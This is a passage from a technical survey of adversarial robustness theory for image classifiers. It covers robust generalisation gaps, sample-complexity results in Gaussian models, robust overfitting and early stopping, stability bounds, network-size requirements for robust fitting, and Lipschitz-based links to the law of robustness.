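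Here $s_i$ limits how much layer $i$ can stretch a vector, $a_i$ limits the sum of the layer's absolute weights, and $B_\rho$ is the greatest length of a perturbed input. Setting $\rho=0$ gives an early version of the clean bound. Under a per-pixel attack, $B_\rho$ is at most the greatest length of a clean input plus $\rho\sqrt d$, so this bound still contains the $\sqrt d$ from Yin and colleagues' lower bound.

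Xiao and colleagues prove that the best known upper bounds on the robust and standard generalisation gaps nearly match. This is weaker than their conclusion that the complexity of robust and standard generalisation is "nearly identical", because the true gaps could differ greatly below those bounds. A network trained with attacks can also have different weights from one trained without them. The product of the $s_i$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$, which More and colleagues use more directly in their 2026 complexity argument.

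PAC-Bayesian analysis, which examines how much a network's behaviour changes when its weights are slightly randomised, gives a bound of similar form. In the version stated in *S2O* (2026), a Euclidean attack of radius $\rho$ changes the complexity term only by replacing the largest input length $B$ with $B+\rho$. For the uniform grey CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 128/255, this increases the length by less than 2%. The bound also depends on the network's width, depth and weight norms.

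Experiments disagree about how input dimension affects the gap. Yin and colleagues found that the gap grew with dimension. *Concave Certificates* (2026) reports the opposite from experiments that built on their design. With 1,000 MNIST training images, inputs with 196 values gave a larger gap than inputs with 3,136. Greater depth or width did not make the gap increase sharply. The dependence on $d$ in a worst-case bound is therefore a poor guide to the gap of a particular trained network.

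### A Gaussian model in which robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a model in which the gap can be calculated by hand. The label $y$ is $\pm1$ with equal probability, and the input is $x=y\theta+\tau g$, where $\theta$ is a fixed vector of length $\sqrt d$ and $g$ is standard Gaussian noise. The noise size $\tau$ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. A learner can estimate $\theta$ by the average $w$ of the vectors $y_ix_i$ over the training set, then classify new inputs by the sign of $w\cdot x$.

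Suppose $d=10{,}000$, every entry of $\theta$ is 1, and $\tau=5$. With a single training example, each entry of $w$ is 1 plus noise with standard deviation 5. For a new input, $y\,w\cdot x$ averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier makes only about 6 mistakes per 100,000 clean inputs.

An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to $\rho=0.5$, a tenth of the noise, can lower every score by about 20,300, because the absolute entries of $w$ add up to about 40,700. This reverses the decision on nearly every new input. The training example is still classified correctly because $w$ contains exactly the same noise as the example, which makes its score the squared length of $w$, about 260,000. The robust training error is therefore 0, while the robust generalisation error is almost 1.

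A robust classifier exists. If $w$ were equal to $\theta$, new inputs would score about 10,000 and the attack would lower this by only 5,000. Averaging 25 examples brings $w$ close enough to $\theta$ by reducing the noise in each entry from 5 to 1. The absolute values of the entries then add up to about 11,700, so the attack lowers scores by about 5,800 and almost no new input fails. In general, the learner needs on the order of $\tau^2$ examples, which is of order $\sqrt d$ when $\tau$ is as large as the model allows. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give the same requirement for this averaging rule.

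No other learning method can do much better. *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates a lower bound showing that with fewer than about $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, any algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $(1-1/d)/2$, hardly better than guessing. One labelled example is enough for a small clean error, so a small robust error requires about $\sqrt d$ times as many examples, up to a logarithmic factor. *Robust Alignment* adds that on the order of $\sqrt d$ unlabelled examples can make up the difference.

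*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies the difference in clean test loss between a robustly trained linear classifier and a normally trained one. With Gaussian data, this difference first grows with $n$ and later shrinks if the attack is weaker than the class signal in every coordinate. If the attack is stronger than the signal in every coordinate, the difference keeps growing. Because both losses are measured on clean data, this is not the robust generalisation gap, and its growth does not contradict the point above.

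### Robust learning outside the chosen class

The averaging rule fails when it has too few examples. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) describes classes in which a much larger group of learning rules fails however many examples there are. The paper measures a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of points to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels. Without an attacker, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning. With enough examples, the classifier in the class that makes the fewest training mistakes will have a test error close to the lowest in the class.

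Their counterexample can be pictured with $3m$ images, all labelled $+1$, whose surrounding balls do not overlap. For every choice of $m$ of these images, the class contains one classifier that labels a hidden point near each chosen image $-1$ and everything else $+1$. No two classifiers share a hidden point, so at most one classifier labels any given point $-1$, and the VC dimension is therefore at most 1. But an attacker can move each chosen image onto its hidden point, so each classifier fails under attack on exactly its $m$ chosen images.

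Suppose the data come from $2m$ of the images, so that one classifier in the class has no robust error. After $m$ examples, a learner restricted to the class must pick a classifier with $m$ vulnerable images. At best, it can choose them all from images it has not seen, but at least half of those are among the $2m$. On average, it therefore fails under attack on at least a quarter of the data. Montasser and colleagues combined such classes for every $m$, so no finite training set is large enough for all of them.

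The classifier that labels all $3m$ images and their surroundings $+1$ has no robust error, but it isn't in the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that for any class of finite VC dimension, some rule that may return a classifier from outside the class learns robustly. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, notes that the sample size this rule needs is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension.

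The hidden points are an extreme example of how taking the maximum over perturbations can make a loss class richer. The classifiers here all behave the same on clean images, but their robust losses form a very rich class. This cannot happen with linear classifiers, because their VC dimension does not increase under attack, as shown in a proof by Cullina and colleagues that Yin and colleagues cite. Neural networks are flexible enough to have small vulnerable regions, but the theorem does not establish how often training produces them.

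### Robust overfitting and early stopping

More training can increase robust test error. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and recorded the errors throughout training. After 100 passes through the data, they reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Robust test error soon fell to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried.

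| Data set | Per-pixel attack: lowest / final robust test error | Euclidean attack: lowest / final |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% / 45.6% | 25.2% / 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% / 51.4% | 28.4% / 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% / 78.6% | 56.8% / 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% / 85.5% | 63.0% / 94.8% |

The radius was 8/255 per pixel or 128/255 in Euclidean distance, with smaller values for ImageNet.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to decide when to stop, and a smaller network reached a robust test error of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% it reached at its best point in training. They also compared early stopping with TRADES, a more elaborate training method with a reported error of 43.4%. With the same architecture and type of attack, early-stopped adversarial training reached 42.3%. Much of the apparent progress from newer methods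 therefore came from stopping at a good time.

Other common remedies for overfitting, used until the end of training, did not beat early stopping. Penalising large weights gave a robust test error of 53% to 55%, and two methods that alter or blend the training images gave about 49%. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier gave an average final error of 47.1%, but the error varied widely between passes through the training data and was 40.2% at its lowest. This agrees with the Gaussian model, in which unlabelled data can replace labelled data, although Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose the 40.2% result.

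Network size had a different effect from training time. Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets, a type of image network, at many widths and found robust overfitting at every one. But the lowest robust test error reached during training kept falling as the networks became wider. The robust test error at the end of training followed a double-descent curve, rising over an intermediate range of widths and then falling again. How large a network must be to make low robust test error possible is a separate question about approximation.

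### Random features, where extra parameters can hurt

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, found that more parameters can raise robust test error in a model they could solve exactly. The model is a random-features network with $p$ neurons, in which training adjusts only the output weights. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the labels are $y=\beta\cdot x$ plus noise, where $\beta$ has length 1. They derived a formula for the robust generalisation error after adversarial training with a Euclidean radius $\rho$, in the limit where the number of training examples $n$, the input dimension $d$ and $p$ grow in proportion. The formula closely matched simulations with $d=100$ and $n=300$.

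Without an attacker, the test error peaks at $p=n$ and is lowest with infinitely many parameters. With an attacker of radius up to 0.5 and no label noise, the robust error is lowest at a finite $p$ larger than $n$ and rises as $p$ grows further. Even smaller models can be better when data are plentiful. In one case with $\rho=0.1$ and $n$ at least 100 times $d$, the robust error rises with $p$ over the entire range.

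For $\rho\ge1$, adversarial training does worse than the constant function 0 at every size. Attacks this large are very strong for this problem. If $\rho=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.5$, even the true function $\beta\cdot x$ has a robust error of about 2.6, compared with 1.5 for the constant function. The results for small radii are therefore better evidence about the effect of size.

These results are compatible with the law of robustness, which requires many parameters only of a model that fits noisy labels smoothly. Hassani and Javanmard make the connection by matching scales. Their inputs have length about $\sqrt d$, so an attack of radius $\rho$ corresponds to one of radius $\rho/\sqrt d$ on inputs of length 1. Over that distance, a function with $L=\sqrt{nd/p}$ can change by

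$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\cdot\frac{\rho}{\sqrt d}=\rho\sqrt{\frac np}.$$

To fit the noise and keep this change small, a model needs $p$ to grow at least in proportion to $n$. But Hassani and Javanmard question whether a robust model should fit the noise. A smaller model that leaves some training error can have a small Lipschitz constant without contradicting the law. The law also doesn't guarantee that a larger model will fit the data smoothly or have low robust error on new data.

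The conflict with Rice and colleagues' results on wider networks is harder to resolve. Wide ResNets learn their features, whereas a random-features model can only reweight the features it starts with, and the tasks and attacks also differ. Hassani and Javanmard cite a separate study of wide networks in which extra width improved clean test error but often made the outputs less stable under perturbation. The effect of size on robust test error therefore appears to depend on the model and how it is trained.

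### Stability bounds and training time

Complexity bounds apply to every function in a class and don't depend on how training reaches one of them. Stability analysis compares two training runs on data sets that differ in a single example. If the final models are always close, no single example has much influence, so the gap between training and test error must be small.

Consider two training runs on datasets of $n$ examples that differ in one example. If the loss is smooth and convex and the step size is small enough, a gradient step on the same example never moves the two sets of weights farther apart. The runs can diverge only when training draws the example that differs, which happens about once in $n$ steps. This argument fails for the robust loss because its gradient can jump. For a one-dimensional linear classifier with the loss $-ywx$ and perturbations of size at most $\rho$, the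 worst-case loss is $-ywx+\rho|w|$. When $w$ changes sign, the worst-case perturbation reverses direction and the gradient jumps by $2\rho$. Two runs with weights on either side of zero can therefore move apart even on the same example.

*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) accounts for this by letting the gradient jump by up to $\eta$, which adds at most $\alpha\eta$ to the distance between the runs at each step of size $\alpha$. If $G$ is the greatest rate at which the loss changes with the weights, then after $T$ steps the expected robust generalisation gap in the convex case is at most about

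$$G\,\alpha T\left(\eta+\frac{2G}{n}\right).$$

More data shrinks the second term but not the first. In the one-dimensional example with $\rho=0.1$, $G=1$ and $n=50{,}000$, the first term is 5,000 times larger than the second. The bound grows with training time, which is consistent with the benefit of early stopping, but a growing upper bound does not prove that the gap itself grows. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) uses the same extra term for non-convex losses, such as those of deep networks, where each step can also magnify the existing distance between the runs. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) extends the convex analysis to several computers that train on separate data and share their weights. Its bound also grows with the perturbation radius and the length of training.

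These bounds assume the attack finds the exact maximum, but real training uses projected gradient descent (PGD). Tian analyses the attack procedure itself. In a per-pixel attack, each PGD step moves every pixel up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of the gradient. If the gradient is close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can reverse the move, so similar networks may train on quite different images. Tian attributes robust overfitting under PGD largely to this abrupt change in the training images.

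Tian also took networks from successive stages of adversarial training, used each to alter the data, and trained new networks on the altered images in the ordinary way. The new networks did worse on altered test images when the data came from later stages, so the altered data become harder to learn as adversarial training continues. This trend closely followed the robust generalisation gap of the original training.

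Other explanations of robust overfitting conflict. Tian cites one that attributes it to training examples with a high adversarial loss and another that attributes it to those with a low adversarial loss, and suggests that there may be several causes. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) does not consider the training procedure. It bounds the generalisation error of optimal robust classifiers by the Wasserstein distance between the training sample and the full distribution. This is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other.

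## Approximation arguments: robust networks that exist but may not be found

A large robust generalisation gap could mean that no network does well on new data under attack. The universal approximation theorem seems to rule this out. Under this theorem, large enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) states the theorem for every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, including ReLU. So if a continuous robust classifier exists, some ReLU network comes arbitrarily close to it.

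When the classes are a distance $\Delta>0$ apart, one does exist. With $A$ and $B$ again denoting the inputs labelled $-1$ and $+1$, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, use the function

$$f^*(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,A)-\mathrm{dist}(x,B)}{\mathrm{dist}(x,A)+\mathrm{dist}(x,B)},$$

which equals $-1$ on $A$ and $+1$ on $B$ and has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2/\Delta$. In the one-dimensional example this is 5, half the slope of the earlier ramp, because only the sign has to survive the attack.

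If an attacker moves an input from $B$ by up to $\rho$, $f^*$ stays at or above $1-\lambda$, where

$$\lambda=\frac{2\rho}{\Delta}$$

is the share of the way to the midpoint between the classes that the attacker can cover. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured give a $\lambda$ of about 0.06 for Restricted ImageNet, 0.27 for MNIST, 0.29 for CIFAR-10 and 0.66 for SVHN. A network that differs from $f^*$ by less than $1-\lambda$ everywhere makes no mistakes under attack, on the training set or on new data. If the CIFAR-10 distances hold for the whole distribution, an approximation error of 0.7 would be good enough.

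But the theorem does not bound the size of the network, and training may not find a robust network even if one exists.

### How many parameters a robust fit to the training set takes

Li and colleagues proved that fitting the training set robustly takes fairly few parameters. If the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and $\rho<\Delta/4$, some ReLU network with about $nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, has zero robust training error. Like the bump function, the network can use about $d$ parameters for each training example, in this case to check whether the input lies within $\rho$ of that example.

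The number $nd$ also appears in the 2021 law, which requires at least that many parameters for a noisy fit with a constant $L$. Li and colleagues' theorem shows that $nd$ parameters are sufficient, but the best lower bound in their paper is only of order $\sqrt{nd}$. For MNIST, $nd$ is 47 million and $\sqrt{nd}$ is about 6,900.

The lower bound builds on *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019), which measures capacity by the VC dimension. The paper proves that if a class can robustly fit any $n$ points more than $2\rho$ apart, with any labels, its VC dimension is at least of order $nd$. Without an attacker, a four-layer network with order $n$ parameters can fit any labels, and its VC dimension is at most of order $n\log n$.

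Two training points show where the factor $d$ comes from. Let $s\in\{-1,+1\}^d$, and give $s$ the label $+1$ and $-s$ the label $-1$. Half the distance between them is $\sqrt d$. If $\rho$ lies between $\sqrt{d-1}$ and $\sqrt d$, the unit vector along coordinate $j$ lies in the ball around $s$ when $s_j=+1$ and in the ball around $-s$ when $s_j=-1$. A robust fit must therefore give these $d$ unit vectors the labels $s_1,\dots,s_d$. Because $s$ was arbitrary, the class can label $d$ points in every possible way, and $n/2$ such pairs, placed far apart, yield $nd/2$ points. The VC dimension of a ReLU network with $p$ parameters is at most of order $p^2$, so $p$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{nd}$.

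This example needs balls that almost touch, with $\lambda$ at least 0.9993 when $d=784$. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) covers smaller values of $\lambda$, using Euclidean distance. Its version of the VC argument shows that at least order $\sqrt{n/(1-\lambda^2)}$ parameters are needed, which at $\lambda=0.3$ is only 5% more than the $\sqrt n$ needed without an attacker.

They obtained a stronger bound for moderate $\lambda$ from the width of the first layer. Suppose the training set contains the origin with one label and the $d$ standard unit vectors with the other. A first layer with $m$ neurons ignores input changes along at least $d-m$ independent directions. At least one of these unit vectors lies within $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the subspace they span. The classes are a distance 1 apart, so perturbing both the origin and that unit vector can close a distance of $2\rho=\lambda$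 between them. If $\lambda>\sqrt{m/d}$, the attacker can therefore give two inputs with different labels the same output. A robust fit needs $m\ge\lambda^2d$, which for $d=784$ and $\lambda=0.3$ means 71 neurons and about 56,000 first-layer weights.

For the upper bounds, Kim and colleagues project the inputs onto $m$ dimensions. This shrinks the distances between training points to about $\sqrt{m/d}$ times their original length but leaves the radius of the balls unchanged. If $m$ is a large enough multiple of $\lambda^2d$, the balls stay disjoint, so the network can work with the projected points. For very small $\lambda$, a few dimensions are enough, and the network can use a more efficient method that divides the projected space into a grid and memorises one label per cell.

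| Range of $\lambda$ | Sufficient parameters, up to logarithms | Where the fit is correct |
|---|---|---|
| up to $1/(5n\sqrt d)$ | $\sqrt n$ | everywhere in each ball |
| from there to $1/(5\sqrt d)$ | $n\,d^{1/4}\lambda^{1/2}$ | all but an arbitrarily small share of each ball |
| above $1/(5\sqrt d)$ | $n\,d^2\lambda^4$ | everywhere in each ball |

In the top row, robustness needs no extra parameters, but for data of MNIST's size this requires $\lambda$ to be below about one in eight million. The middle row does not give zero robust training error as defined here, because the network is wrong on thin slices that an attacker can look for. At $\lambda=0.3$ the bottom row applies and gives about 300 million parameters, so the gap between the upper and lower bounds is still wide. Kim and colleagues count weights that are zero while Li and colleagues do not, so the 300 million is hard to compare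 with the earlier 47 million.

### How many parameters new data can require

On new data, the network has to be right throughout the two classes, not only near the $n$ training points. A network can approximate $f^*$ by dividing the space into small cells and storing a value for each. Li and colleagues used this construction to show that about $((1-\lambda)\Delta/2)^{-d}$ parameters are enough for zero robust generalisation error. The number of cells is exponential in $d$, as in Wu and colleagues' covering argument.

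Li and colleagues also proved that for some separated classes, a network needs exponentially many parameters even to reach zero test error on clean data. Networks of ordinary size classify clean images well, so these classes can't be much like images. Their main theorem therefore also assumes that a hyperplane separates the classes, which makes clean classification easy.

The construction places points on a grid in the first $d-1$ coordinates and gives each one an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above $1/2$ for points labelled $+1$ and slightly below for the others. The hyperplane at $1/2$ classifies all the points correctly, but an attacker can move every point onto it. A robust classifier must still label the points correctly there, where they differ only in grid position, so it has to store all the labels.

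With a grid spacing of $1/4$ and $d=784$, there are $4^{783}$ labels, or about $10^{471}$. Because the VC dimension of a ReLU network grows only polynomially with its size, the network must be exponentially large. A counting argument extends this to networks that misclassify up to a tenth of the points. The robust generalisation error stays above a positive constant unless the network has at least on the order of $(1/\Delta)^{(d-1)/6}$ parameters, which is about $10^{78}$ in the example. The theorem assumes that the distribution does not greatly under-represent any part of the data. It holds for any positive radius because the points can lie as close to the hyperplane as necessary.

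Li and colleagues conjecture that networks do badly on attacked test images because of their limited expressive power, not because of flaws in training algorithms. The theorem is weak evidence for this, because the hard label patterns have no regularity from one grid point to the next, and nothing suggests that image classes are like that. A larger network wouldn't help a learner in the example anyway. A training set of realistic size contains almost none of the labels, and the learner could only guess the rest once the attacker had removed the information in the last coordinate.

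Images probably lie near a surface of much lower dimension $k$. For classes on a sufficiently regular $k$-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues approximate $f^*$ only on the surface, one patch at a time. This reduces the sufficient size to

$$\left(\frac{2\sqrt d}{(1-\lambda)\Delta}\right)^{\tilde k},\qquad \tilde k=O(k\log d),$$

for per-pixel attacks that keep the input on the surface. Real attacks need not do that. Their lower bound, for surfaces with non-negative curvature (in the sense of Ricci), is of order $(\Delta\sqrt{d/k})^{-k/2}$, so it is still exponential in $k$.

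By one estimate, MNIST has about 10 intrinsic dimensions. With $k=10$, $\Delta=0.737$ and all constants set to 1, the sufficient network size is about $10^{134}$ parameters. The lower bound is less than one parameter, because it is informative only when $\Delta$ is below $\sqrt{k/d}$, or about 0.11. These bounds therefore do not show whether a network of practical size could have a small robust generalisation error on MNIST.

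### Fixed architectures and uncomputable networks

Bastounis and colleagues argue that stable and accurate networks exist but that standard training cannot find them. In their example, the labels alternate between 0 and 1 in stripes along the first coordinate, and the stripes become narrower as that coordinate approaches zero. The second coordinate is a tiny positive number if the label is 1 and zero if the label is 0. A network can therefore compute the label by dividing the second coordinate by that tiny number.

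An attacker can erase this information with a tiny change that moves all the points onto a line along which the labels alternate. A ReLU network of fixed size can switch between high and low outputs only a limited number of times along a line, so if the labels alternate often enough, it must misclassify some points.

The formal theorem applies to any ReLU architecture with hidden layers of widths $m_1,\dots,m_D$. Let $\Pi=(m_1+1)\cdots(m_D+1)$. For any limit on the size of the attack, there are distributions for which three statements hold with high probability, once the training and test sets together contain at least a constant times $(q\,\Pi)^{3/2}$ points. First, some network with this architecture classifies all the points correctly. Second, for every network with this architecture, a single perturbation within the limit, changing at most two coordinates, causes errors on at least $q$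 of the points. Third, a network with different dimensions is correct throughout a small ball around each point.

The proof does not depend on training, because the second statement covers every network with the given architecture. The theorem is another result about size, in which the amount of data grows while the architecture stays the same. Bastounis and colleagues consider it a barrier to current methods because practitioners choose an architecture and then train within it. For the same reason, neither adversarial training nor a threshold applied to the output can overcome the barrier.

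The conditions are far from those of ordinary image classification. The smallest eight-layer network that von Berg and colleagues trained on MNIST has 128 neurons in each hidden layer, which gives $\Pi=129^8$. Even with $q=1$ and the constant set to 1, the theorem requires about $2\times10^{25}$ data points. Raising $q$ from 1 to 4 takes eight times as many points, so the guaranteed number of errors grows more slowly than the data. The theorem is therefore compatible with a robust generalisation error close to zero. It establishes instability at some of the data points, which is closer to a worst-case property than to an average.

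The stable network is robust only at a tiny radius. The radius of the balls on which it is guaranteed to be correct shrinks with the fourth power of the number of points. For 60,000 points, again with the constant set to 1, it is less than $10^{-19}$, far below the radii that experimenters use.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that, for any fixed architecture and any algorithm, including randomised ones, there are training sets that some network with that architecture fits, but for which the algorithm fails to compute the outputs of any such network, even roughly. The probability of failure can be arbitrarily close to 1/2. The training set must contain at least $3\,\Pi$ points, and the algorithm can read the inputs to any finite precision, but not exactly.

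The striped data make the difficulty plausible. No network of the given size can fit the alternating labels if the second coordinate is exactly zero for all points, but one can if that coordinate is very slightly positive for points with label 1. An algorithm that reads only finitely many digits cannot always tell these cases apart.

Bastounis and colleagues justify assuming inexact inputs on the grounds that computers round numbers such as 1/3, which has no exact binary representation. But image files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which a program can read exactly. The theorem also concerns fitting the training set without an attacker, so it does not explain why a network that fits the training set robustly fails on new data.

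Training can provably reach a robust fit if the network's width can depend on the data. Gao and colleagues analysed two-layer networks with smooth activations and inputs on the unit sphere. They assumed that the function space associated with very wide networks of this kind contains a robust fit. Under this assumption, gradient descent on attacked examples reaches an arbitrarily small training loss against the attack used if the network is wide enough. The result covers only training loss, and their approximation argument generally requires a width exponential in $d$, which they believe is far more than real networks need.

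### Which robust fit training reaches

As the bump function showed, a robust fit to the training set need not be robust elsewhere. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) starts from a classifier of moderate size that does well on clean inputs but fails under attack. It then adds a correction around each training example that gives the whole ball of radius $\rho$ the right label. The resulting classifier has zero robust training error. New inputs rarely fall into these balls, so the corrections hardly change how the classifier treats them, and its robust generalisation error stays high.

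The corrections take about $nd$ parameters. This construction requires only that the classes are more than $2\rho$ apart and that the clean classifier exists. In the worst case, a classifier that is also robust on new data needs exponentially many parameters, by an extension of the grid argument. Li and Li suggest that this difference in size may lead adversarial training to the patched classifier. But gradient descent does not necessarily find the smaller solution, so they also analysed training in a simplified model.

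In this model, each input consists of several patches. One contains the signal $\alpha y w$, where $w$ is a fixed unit vector, $y=\pm1$ is the label and $\alpha$ is the signal's strength. The others contain random noise with no component along $w$. The attacker can shift the signal patch along $w$ by a distance $\rho$ slightly less than $\alpha$, enough to remove almost all of the signal but not to reverse it.

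Li and Li trained a two-layer convolutional network on these data by gradient descent and proved that training has three phases. First, the weights grow along $w$ until the network classifies clean examples correctly. This growth then nearly stops, because the attacked examples contain so little signal that larger weights along $w$ barely reduce their loss. Finally, the weights grow along the noise in the individual training examples, until the noise alone is enough for the network to classify each attacked training example correctly. New examples contain different noise, so in high dimensions robust generalisation error is at least about 1/2, even though clean test error and robust training error are close to zero.

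The network here is expressive enough to be robust. If all its weight vectors pointed along $w$, it would withstand every attack of this kind on new data, because the attacker cannot reverse the signal. Gradient descent does not find these weights because memorising the noise lowers the training loss sooner.

The result depends on a very strong attack. The signals of the two classes are $2\alpha$ apart, so $\lambda=\rho/\alpha$ is close to 1, compared with 0.29 for CIFAR-10. The model could still resemble practice, because the features a network uses may be weaker than the distances between whole images suggest, but Li and Li do not measure this. In their simulation, robust accuracy was 100% on the training set and 17.5% on new data, and clean test accuracy was 98.5%. However, they set both $\rho$ and $\alpha$ to 10, so the attacker can delete the signal completely and no classifier could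 exceed 50% robust accuracy on new data. The simulation therefore does not show that training missed a robust solution.

Their experiments on images support the claim that robust memorisation requires extra network size. On MNIST, with a per-pixel radius of 0.3, small convolutional networks trained adversarially predicted the same class for every image. Robust training accuracy was still 11.7% at eight times the original size and reached 99.3% at twelve times. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 64% to 99.6% as the networks became ten times wider. The robust generalisation gap stayed large at first, then gradually narrowed in the largest networks, which the worst-case bounds do not explain.

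Memorising the training set need not ruin robustness on new data. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, constructed networks that minimise the adversarial training loss, fit even the wrong labels, and still have a robust generalisation error close to the lowest possible. Each network combines a good classifier with a narrow spike around each training example. A spike with a wrong label harms new inputs only if they lie within about $2\rho$ of that example, since the attacker can move them a distance $\rho$ and the spike itself has a radius of about $\rho$. For $n$ examples and per-pixel attacks, the expected excess robust error is at most

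$$3\mu\,n\,\big((4+2C_0)\rho\big)^d .$$

Here $\mu$ is the maximum density of the inputs, and $C_0$, any number between 0 and 1, sets how gradually the spikes fall off. When some labels are noisy, every minimiser of the adversarial training loss among networks of this size has excess error of order at least $n(4\rho)^d$, so the construction is nearly optimal.

The theorem assumes that the classes are at least $2\rho$ apart, that the probability of label $+1$ differs from 1/2 by more than some $\zeta$ at every input, and that this probability is a smooth function with $s$ bounded derivatives. For fixed $d$, the networks then need about $\zeta^{-d/s}\log(1/\zeta)$ parameters plus a term proportional to $n$. Smoothness excludes the irregular label patterns behind Li and colleagues' exponential bound, but the function must be extremely smooth to keep the parameter count manageable. If 5% of labels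 are flipped, $\zeta$ is about 0.45. For $d=3{,}072$, as in CIFAR-10, the factor $\zeta^{-d/s}$ then falls below a million only if $s$ is at least 178.

The density $\mu$ also has to be finite, which fails if images lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface.

The perturbation radius $\rho$ must be less than a sixth of the smallest distance between any two training inputs, including those of the same class. Shi and colleagues consider this realistic because the distance can be as large as $2n^{-1/d}$, which is close to 2 for CIFAR-10. But this is only an upper limit, and the closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 0.212 apart, so $\rho$ must be below 0.035. The usual value of 0.031 is just under this limit, which would be lower still if any two images of the same class were closer together. For SVHN the limit is at most 0.016, about half the usual radius.

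Shi and colleagues prove that these networks exist but leave open how an optimisation algorithm could find them. Even if an algorithm did find them, they could have very large Lipschitz constants $L$. Around a wrongly labelled example, the output has to change sign over a distance of about $C_0\rho$, and $C_0$ can be arbitrarily small. Making these spikes steeper raises $L$ without limit while slightly lowering the bound on robust generalisation error.

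## A direct link through the complexity of the robust loss

Shi and colleagues' networks show that the Lipschitz constant $L$ can be arbitrarily large even when the robust generalisation error is small. In a preprint that aims to answer Bubeck and Sellke's question directly, More and colleagues work with the robust generalisation gap instead. They show that a function with a small $L$ that fits below the noise level must have such a gap, and derive a lower bound on $L$ from this.

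They posted the preprint on 24 February 2026 and revised it the next day. In that revision's abstract, they say they "resolve" the open problem for arbitrary data distributions. In the latest version, they claim only to link the two notions explicitly and call the work a first approach towards unifying them. The February record lists no journal or conference, but the latest version includes the checklist that the NeurIPS conference asks for with submitted papers.

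### Fitting noise forces a robust gap

Suppose that a function fits $\varepsilon$ below the noise level, so its clean training error is at most $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$. Its robust generalisation error is at least $\sigma^2$, like that of every function. Its robust training error is at most $(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+L\rho)^2$, because an attacker can change each output by at most $L\rho$. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives

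$$R_\rho(f)-\hat R_\rho(f)\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+L\rho\big)^2 .$$

The function has memorised part of the noise in the training labels, which doesn't help on new examples because their noise is different. If its slope is small, an attacker who perturbs the training inputs can't undo much of the memorisation, so the robust training error stays low.

For example, take $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\varepsilon=0.16$ and $\rho=0.1$. To relate this radius to MNIST, divide the images by 28, which fits them into a ball of radius 1. An attack that changes each of the 784 pixels by 0.1 on the original scale then has a Euclidean length of 0.1. The clean training error is at most 0.09, whose square root is 0.3. With $L=1$ the robust training error is at most $0.4^2=0.16$, so the gap is at least 0.09. With $L=2$ the bound on the robust training error is $0.5^2=0.25$, which equals the noise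 level, and the forced gap is zero. In general, the forced gap is positive only if

$$L\ <\ \frac{\sigma-\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}}{\rho}.$$

This cut-off limits everything that follows from the inequality.

### The attack barely enlarges a class of smooth functions

By the standard Rademacher bound, the robust generalisation gap is at most twice the complexity of the robust loss class, plus a term for unlucky training sets. With 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$ that term is about 0.025, so a gap of 0.09 requires a complexity of at least about 0.033. It remains to show that the robust losses of functions with a small $L$ cannot reach this complexity when $n$ is large.

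Let $\mathcal F_L$ be the class of all functions with values in $[-1,1]$ and Lipschitz constant at most $L$. For a function $f$ in this class, write $f_+(x)$ and $f_-(x)$ for its largest and smallest outputs within distance $\rho$ of $x$. The squared error is greatest at one of these two extremes, so the robust loss is

$$\max\big\{(f_+(x)-y)^2,\ (f_-(x)-y)^2\big\}.$$

Moving the centre of a ball moves every point in it by the same distance. The largest and smallest outputs over the ball, $f_+$ and $f_-$, therefore change no faster than $f$ itself, so both belong to $\mathcal F_L$. Each robust loss is built from these two members of the original class.

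More and colleagues use this to cover the robust losses with a finite net. If one knows $f_+$ and $f_-$ to within 0.05, one knows the robust loss to within 0.2, because squared error changes at most four times as fast as the output. A net of $N$ functions for $\mathcal F_L$ supplies $N^2$ pairs, which doubles the logarithm of the net's size. Their formal lemma needs one more factor of two in the tolerance and gives

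$$\log\mathcal N(\eta,\text{robust losses})\ \le\ 2\log\mathcal N\big(\tfrac{\eta}{8},\mathcal F_L\big)\ \le\ C_d\left(\frac{1+LD}{\eta}\right)^d .$$

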